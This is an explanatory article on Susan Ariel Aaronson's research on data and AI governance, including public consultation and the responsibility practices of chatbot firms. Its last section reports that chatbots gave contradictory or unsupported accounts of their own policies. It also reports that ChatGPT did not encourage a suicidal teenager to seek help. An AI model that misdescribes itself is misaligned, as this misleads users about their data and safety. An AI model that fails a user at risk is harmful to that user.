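The more indicators a country satisfies, the more comprehensive the Hub considers its approach, so the Hub is measuring breadth. *DataGovHub Paradigm for a Comprehensive Approach to Data Governance*, by Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, says that the first edition did not cover the quality, enforcement or outcomes of data governance. A country could therefore get credit for an unenforced privacy law.

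The latest edition, the fourth, is from June 2024. George Washington University's *New Report Finds the U.S. Has A Lot of Catching Up* (2024) reports that the United Kingdom, Australia, Germany, France and New Zealand came top for the fourth year in a row. Spain, Brazil, the Netherlands, the EU and Canada completed the top ten. Richer countries generally did better. In 2022, Egypt, Algeria, Botswana, Cuba and Tanzania were among the countries that had done least. The United States trailed the rest of the G7, largely because it has no federal data protection law and no agency devoted to personal data.

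Most of the 69 governments had asked for public comments on at least one data policy, but only four listened and responded. By contrast, 42 percent had adopted some kind of responsible AI initiative. The United States did well on that measure in 2024, partly because of President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In March 2025 the Hub asked for comments on its indicators, and it is now updating them for AI.

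The university's description of the Hub as "the only organization in the world" that makes such a map is wrong as a broad claim. The Global Data Barometer also compares countries on data protection, open data and data sharing, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide (2022). Its project director and Aaronson presented their work on the same panel at a United Nations e-commerce conference (Datasphere Initiative, *UNCTAD eCommerce Week data governance thematic session*). Global Trade Alert, which monitors policies that affect world commerce, also tracks rules on data governance.

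Other maps are less direct competitors. *Mapping and Comparing Data Governance Frameworks* (2023), which informed a United Nations group, compares documents and projects, while Datasphere Initiative's *Datasphere Governance Atlas 2025* (2025) covers 420 organisations and funders. In the longer version of its claim, the Hub says that nobody else maps the governance of public, proprietary and personal data together, at both the domestic and the international level. That may well be true of the combination, but other researchers also cover most of the individual subjects.

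## What has she found and argued about AI governance?

The Hub's map showed that most governments ask for comments on data policy, but very few respond to them. In much of her work since 2022, Aaronson has examined whether governments treat the public any better when the subject is AI. She has also extended her earlier arguments about data and trade to AI.

In 2023 she became a co-principal investigator at the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS). She directs its research on data and AI governance, according to her TRAILS profile, *Susan Ariel Aaronson, Co-PI*. The US National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology fund the institute through a grant that runs until 2028, and Aaronson's CV lists $200,000 as her share.

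She also directs GWU's Institute for International Science and Technology Policy, a post she probably took up in 2026. Her July 2025 CV lists her there only as a research professor, and the Elliott School's notice of 6 March 2026, *Chatbots and AI-Enabled Manufacturing*, describes her only as director of the Hub. The institute's home page named her as its director by about September 2026.

### The data behind language models

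In June 2023 Aaronson argued in *Barron's* that Congress should start regulating AI by regulating the data that developers train it on. She wanted a national data protection law and a review of the legality of web scraping, in which software copies text and images from websites in bulk. She also wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to write rules on the data behind AI, because it already makes companies report hacks. Such rules would have left a large gap, since the SEC's disclosure rules mostly apply to listed companies and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was not listed.

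Aaronson made the fuller argument in "Data Disquiet", which CIGI published in March 2024. She identified four problems with how developers get the enormous collections of text that large language models learn from. Suppose a developer's software copies all of a nurse's free website about living with diabetes. First, the nurse holds the copyright and may not have agreed to the copying. Second, some of the posts may contain personal information about patients. Third, the nurse put the site on the open web for people to read, and has little protection against a company copying all of it. Fourth, some of the advice may be out of date, and no clear rule requires the developer to check.

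Aaronson criticized governments for dealing with these problems separately. Many parties handle the data before it reaches a user, and none of them can see the whole supply chain or is responsible for all of it. She wanted policymakers to look at the chain as a system.

She looked only at governments that had already taken specific steps on generative AI, which is not a representative sample, so the study cannot show how common the failure was. It is still a reasonable test, because governments that had done nothing were unlikely to have a more systematic approach. It is less clear what a systematic approach would require. Her own proposals in *Barron's* were also separate measures, and a legislature may have no other way to act.

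In November 2024, she broadened this position from earlier that year in an essay for CIGI, "Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI". She has since turned to what governments do with data. In the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy*, she argues that the United States is copying China's centralised approach to data, and that this puts privacy, security and democratic accountability at risk.

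### AI nationalism

Aaronson uses "AI nationalism" to mean government policies that favour a country's own AI industry, often at other countries' expense. She wrote about it for CIGI in September 2024 and again in "The Dangers of AI Nationalism, AI Sovereignty and Beggar-thy-Neighbor Policies", published in the *Journal of World Trade* in June 2025. A "beggar-thy-neighbour" policy makes one country better off by making others worse off. The standard examples are the tariffs of the early 1930s. Aaronson's first book discusses the 1934 trade act, which was meant to undo them.

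Export restrictions are the simplest way for this to happen in AI. Developers need advanced chips, which only a few countries can supply. If a government keeps the chips at home, its own companies have more of them and foreign companies have fewer.

Subsidies work less directly. In July 2024 Aaronson warned in *Fortune* that AI "could become the new steel". Governments that subsidised steel mills ended up with more steel than their economies could use, and the mills sold the surplus abroad at prices that unsubsidised competitors could not match. She made the argument to Australia's foreign ministry that month, and to the US State and Commerce departments in November. In 2026 she and Michael Moreno, a research associate at GWU, extended it to factories that use AI, which they argued could bring a new era of overcapacity and change which countries trade and which firms dominate.

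The comparison with steel leaves out the buyers. Cheap foreign steel hurts steelmakers but helps builders, and cheap foreign AI would likewise help the many countries that have no AI industry of their own.

Governments also have serious reasons for these policies. A government that keeps advanced chips from a hostile army wants the other side to lose, so the argument that the policy hurts its neighbour will not persuade it. Smaller countries worry that their hospitals and ministries will come to depend on systems that a foreign company or government can switch off.

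The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) gives this second argument some support. It simulates how AI might affect incomes by 2040. If poorer economies fail to catch up in technology, their incomes rise by 8 percent, compared with 14 percent in rich economies. If they close half the gap in digital infrastructure and adopt AI more widely, their incomes rise by 15 percent. A poor country therefore has good reason to build up its own capacity. Doing so need not take anything from its neighbours, unlike blocking their access to chips or data.

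### The WTO's report on AI

In *AI and Trade: The WTO's Thoughtful but Incomplete Assessment* (December 2025), Aaronson examines a report that the WTO decided to produce in 2024. The report was organized around two questions: how the WTO could help spread the benefits of AI widely, and how governments could coordinate their response to AI's problems.

Both questions appear in the foreword to the WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2024), so this is almost certainly the report she meant. The WTO thanks her there as one of 29 outsiders who commented during the initial drafting and as one of ten people who answered its survey of academics. It does not name her in the acknowledgements to the 2025 report, which builds on the 2024 one.

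She recommended that the WTO work with civil society groups that know about competition policy and data governance, and do more research on global issues related to trade. She also wanted it to use its trade policy reviews, in which members examine one another's policies, to understand global data markets better. This last idea is the most practical, because the reviews already exist and need no new treaty. The reviews might expose a policy that harms other countries, but they could not make a government drop it.

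### Do governments listen to the public about AI?

Aaronson's largest body of evidence on AI is about public consultation. As in her 1996 book on trade, she argues that people will not trust policies that officials make without them. She and Adam Zable found that 43 of the 68 countries and the EU on the Hub's map had a national AI strategy by October 2022. Only 18 had tried to involve their citizens in writing it. Thirteen had openly invited comments, and four could show that the comments had affected the final text.

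In a separate study of 814 AI programmes that 62 countries had reported to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, Aaronson found government evaluations of only four. The OECD replied that most of the programmes dated from 2019 or 2020 and that it might be too early to evaluate them, but she answered that some had begun decades ago.

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia in detail. CIGI published the study that December as "Public Concerns About AI Are Getting Lost in Translation". Aaronson and Moreno chose these countries because they are in different regions, their governments publish the comments they receive, and the pair's earlier work had not covered all three together. They asked how and when each government approached the public, what it gave people to read, whether it tried to reach a broad range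 of people, who responded, and whether officials showed that they had used the answers.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | Draft roadmap for ethical AI |
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Submissions per million people | about 19 | about 1 | about 1.4 |
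| Largest group | Individuals (36%) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |
| Next largest | Firms (24%) | Firms (9%) | Private sector (25%) |

The rates per million are based on populations of about 27 million, 340 million and 53 million. The Australian percentages cover the 447 submissions the government published. Respondents in Colombia stated on a form which sector they worked in, so the "academics" there are individuals too, and Colombia's percentages are not really comparable with the others.

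None of the governments made commenting easy. The US agency in charge, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), supplied background and definitions but asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. It publicized the consultation mostly through an official notice and speeches at Washington think tanks. Colombia's science ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry advertised the consultation on social media only five days before the deadline.

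Australia did much more. It published a discussion paper, allowed two months for replies and held a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables, with 549 participants in all. At the time, a royal commission was reporting on "Robodebt", a scheme that had used an algorithm to make unlawful welfare debt claims. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made Australians more willing to take part.

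### What the low numbers can show

Aaronson and Moreno emphasise that less than one percent of each population responded. That is true but a strange standard, because one percent of Australians would be about 270,000 people, and no department could read that many submissions on AI policy carefully. Aaronson and Moreno do not say how many responses would have been enough, or how many a consultation on another technical subject usually gets.

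Counting submissions also doesn't show how many people hold a view. One of the Australian submissions came from the Insurance Council of Australia, which represents an industry, and a charity or trade union may represent thousands of people. But officials might learn nothing new from a thousand copies of a campaign letter. If a government wants to know what the public thinks, a survey of a thousand randomly chosen people is much better than an open call. A consultation is more useful for finding objections and practical problems that officials have missed, and a few good submissions may be enough for that.

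Who responded matters more than how many did, and the evidence on this is mixed. Colombia heard mostly from people in universities, and nearly 80 percent of respondents claimed expertise in education, research and innovation, which supports the complaint about a narrow audience. But George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) overstates this by reporting that most submissions came from "academics, firms, and policy insiders". In the United States, about three-quarters came from individuals, a third of them anonymous. Some of these gave only an occupation, such as "artist". They may have been unusually interested in open AI models, but it is hard to see how anyone could identify them as insiders.

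### What officials did with the comments

The study is stronger on how the NTIA responded to the comments. In March 2024 the head of the agency said that it had "listened to concerns", without saying what they were. The agency's report that July mentioned the consultation but did not show how the comments had influenced the report.

Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told Moreno by email that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones. But Aaronson and Moreno found that the final text kept the draft's structure and content, with no changes attributed to the public. This is their most convincing case because they could compare the draft with the final text.

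In January 2024, Australia published a response that described what people had said and matched their concerns to actions. It set up a temporary expert group, which operated until that September, to advise on AI safeguards, and promised to consider a permanent one. It also replied to specific suggestions, including one from an anonymous person.

Aaronson and Moreno then placed each country on a scale of public participation that runs from informing people, through consulting and involving them, to letting them decide. They added steps for acknowledging comments and responding to them. All three countries informed and consulted people and acknowledged their comments, but none got credit for responding. These equal ratings are harsh on Australia and hide the clearest difference Aaronson and Moreno found, which is that public comments there influenced the creation of the expert group. They must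 want a larger change of policy before they call a government responsive, but they do not say how large.

### Their recommendations, and Canada

The published version has eight recommendations, which the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Spreadsheets for Public Concerns about AI are Getting Lost in Translation* lists. Governments should:

- support AI literacy;
- monitor public comment consistently;
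- publicise calls for comment online and offline;
- hold regular online town halls;
- try new ways of engaging people, such as policy hackathons;
- make sure that under-represented groups take part;
- respond to what people say;
- do more to give citizens an opportunity to comment.

Most of these recommendations would bring in more comments. Only the recommendation to respond deals directly with officials who ignore the comments they already have, and it gives them no new reason to change. Better publicity could make things worse if more people write and then hear nothing. According to OECD figures that Aaronson and Moreno cite, only 32 percent of people in member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions from a public consultation.

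The same problem affects their suggestion that AI could help. In a Carnegie Mellon University experiment they describe, groups of 75 people deliberated using software modelled on how flocks of birds reach decisions. More than 80 percent felt "more heard" than in an ordinary chat room. But a government could make people feel heard and still ignore them, which is roughly what Aaronson and Moreno accuse these three of doing. They also suggest, more modestly, that language models could summarise large numbers of comments, which would at least give governments one less excuse for not reading them.

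In May 2026 they extended the comparison to Canada, which they had left out of the 2025 study because, for privacy reasons, it does not publish all the comments it receives. The Living Library's *Meaningful Engagement* summarises the paper. Canada had said it wanted to hear from a wide range of people about AI and offered them a few ways to take part, but Aaronson and Moreno thought it could do much more. They recommended building public knowledge of AI, recruiting civil society groups to spread the word and opening a permanent online portal for questions and feedback. They also proposed an ombudsperson in every government department to investigate and resolve complaints about AI, which improves on the earlier list by making someone responsible for answering the public.

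### AI safety and the companies

On 31 October 2023, the day before Britain's international summit on AI safety, Aaronson published an article in *Barron's* whose headline described AI safety as "a real problem" and the summit as inadequate. Her 2026 work on chatbots better reflects her current concerns. It deals with harm to individual users rather than the catastrophic risks that many people associate with AI safety.

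She and Moreno have published two studies of OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both compare what the companies say on their websites with their technical documents and their chatbots' answers. In *Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?*, Moreno and Aaronson (2025) found large gaps between what the firms said about responsible AI and what they did. One of their measures, how often technical documents used terms connected with responsible AI, was weak because documents about how engineers built a model will naturally consist mostly of engineering. Those terms made up 0.004 percent of the words in three companies' technical documents, according to George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025).

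The second study, Aaronson and Moreno's *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), dropped the word counts and focused on users' rights and welfare. None of the four companies said on its website who in the firm was accountable for responsible AI. All four used personal data, and DeepSeek offered no way to opt out. In its technical documents, xAI said it was working to prevent severe, large-scale harms, but gave little detail about how it protected individual users.

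Aaronson and Moreno also asked an older and a newer model from each company five questions, including what the chatbot does when a user talks about self-harm. They acknowledge that chatbots are not designed to give verified information about themselves, as the answers show. GPT-4o said that OpenAI trains on conversations only if users opt in, while GPT-5 said that the company may do so unless they opt out. Grok 4 described a self-harm protocol that it follows "every single time", but the researchers found no self-harm policy on xAI's website.

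Asking a chatbot what it would do is also weak evidence of what it does. The study opens with a sixteen-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after repeatedly confiding in ChatGPT, which did not encourage him to seek professional help. Yet when Aaronson and Moreno asked GPT-4o about its protocol, it listed encouraging professional help as one of the steps. Testing the models with realistic conversations would have been more informative. The first study concluded that governments will have to regulate companies or give them incentives if they want responsible behaviour, and the names missing from the websites are better evidence for that than the chatbots' answers.
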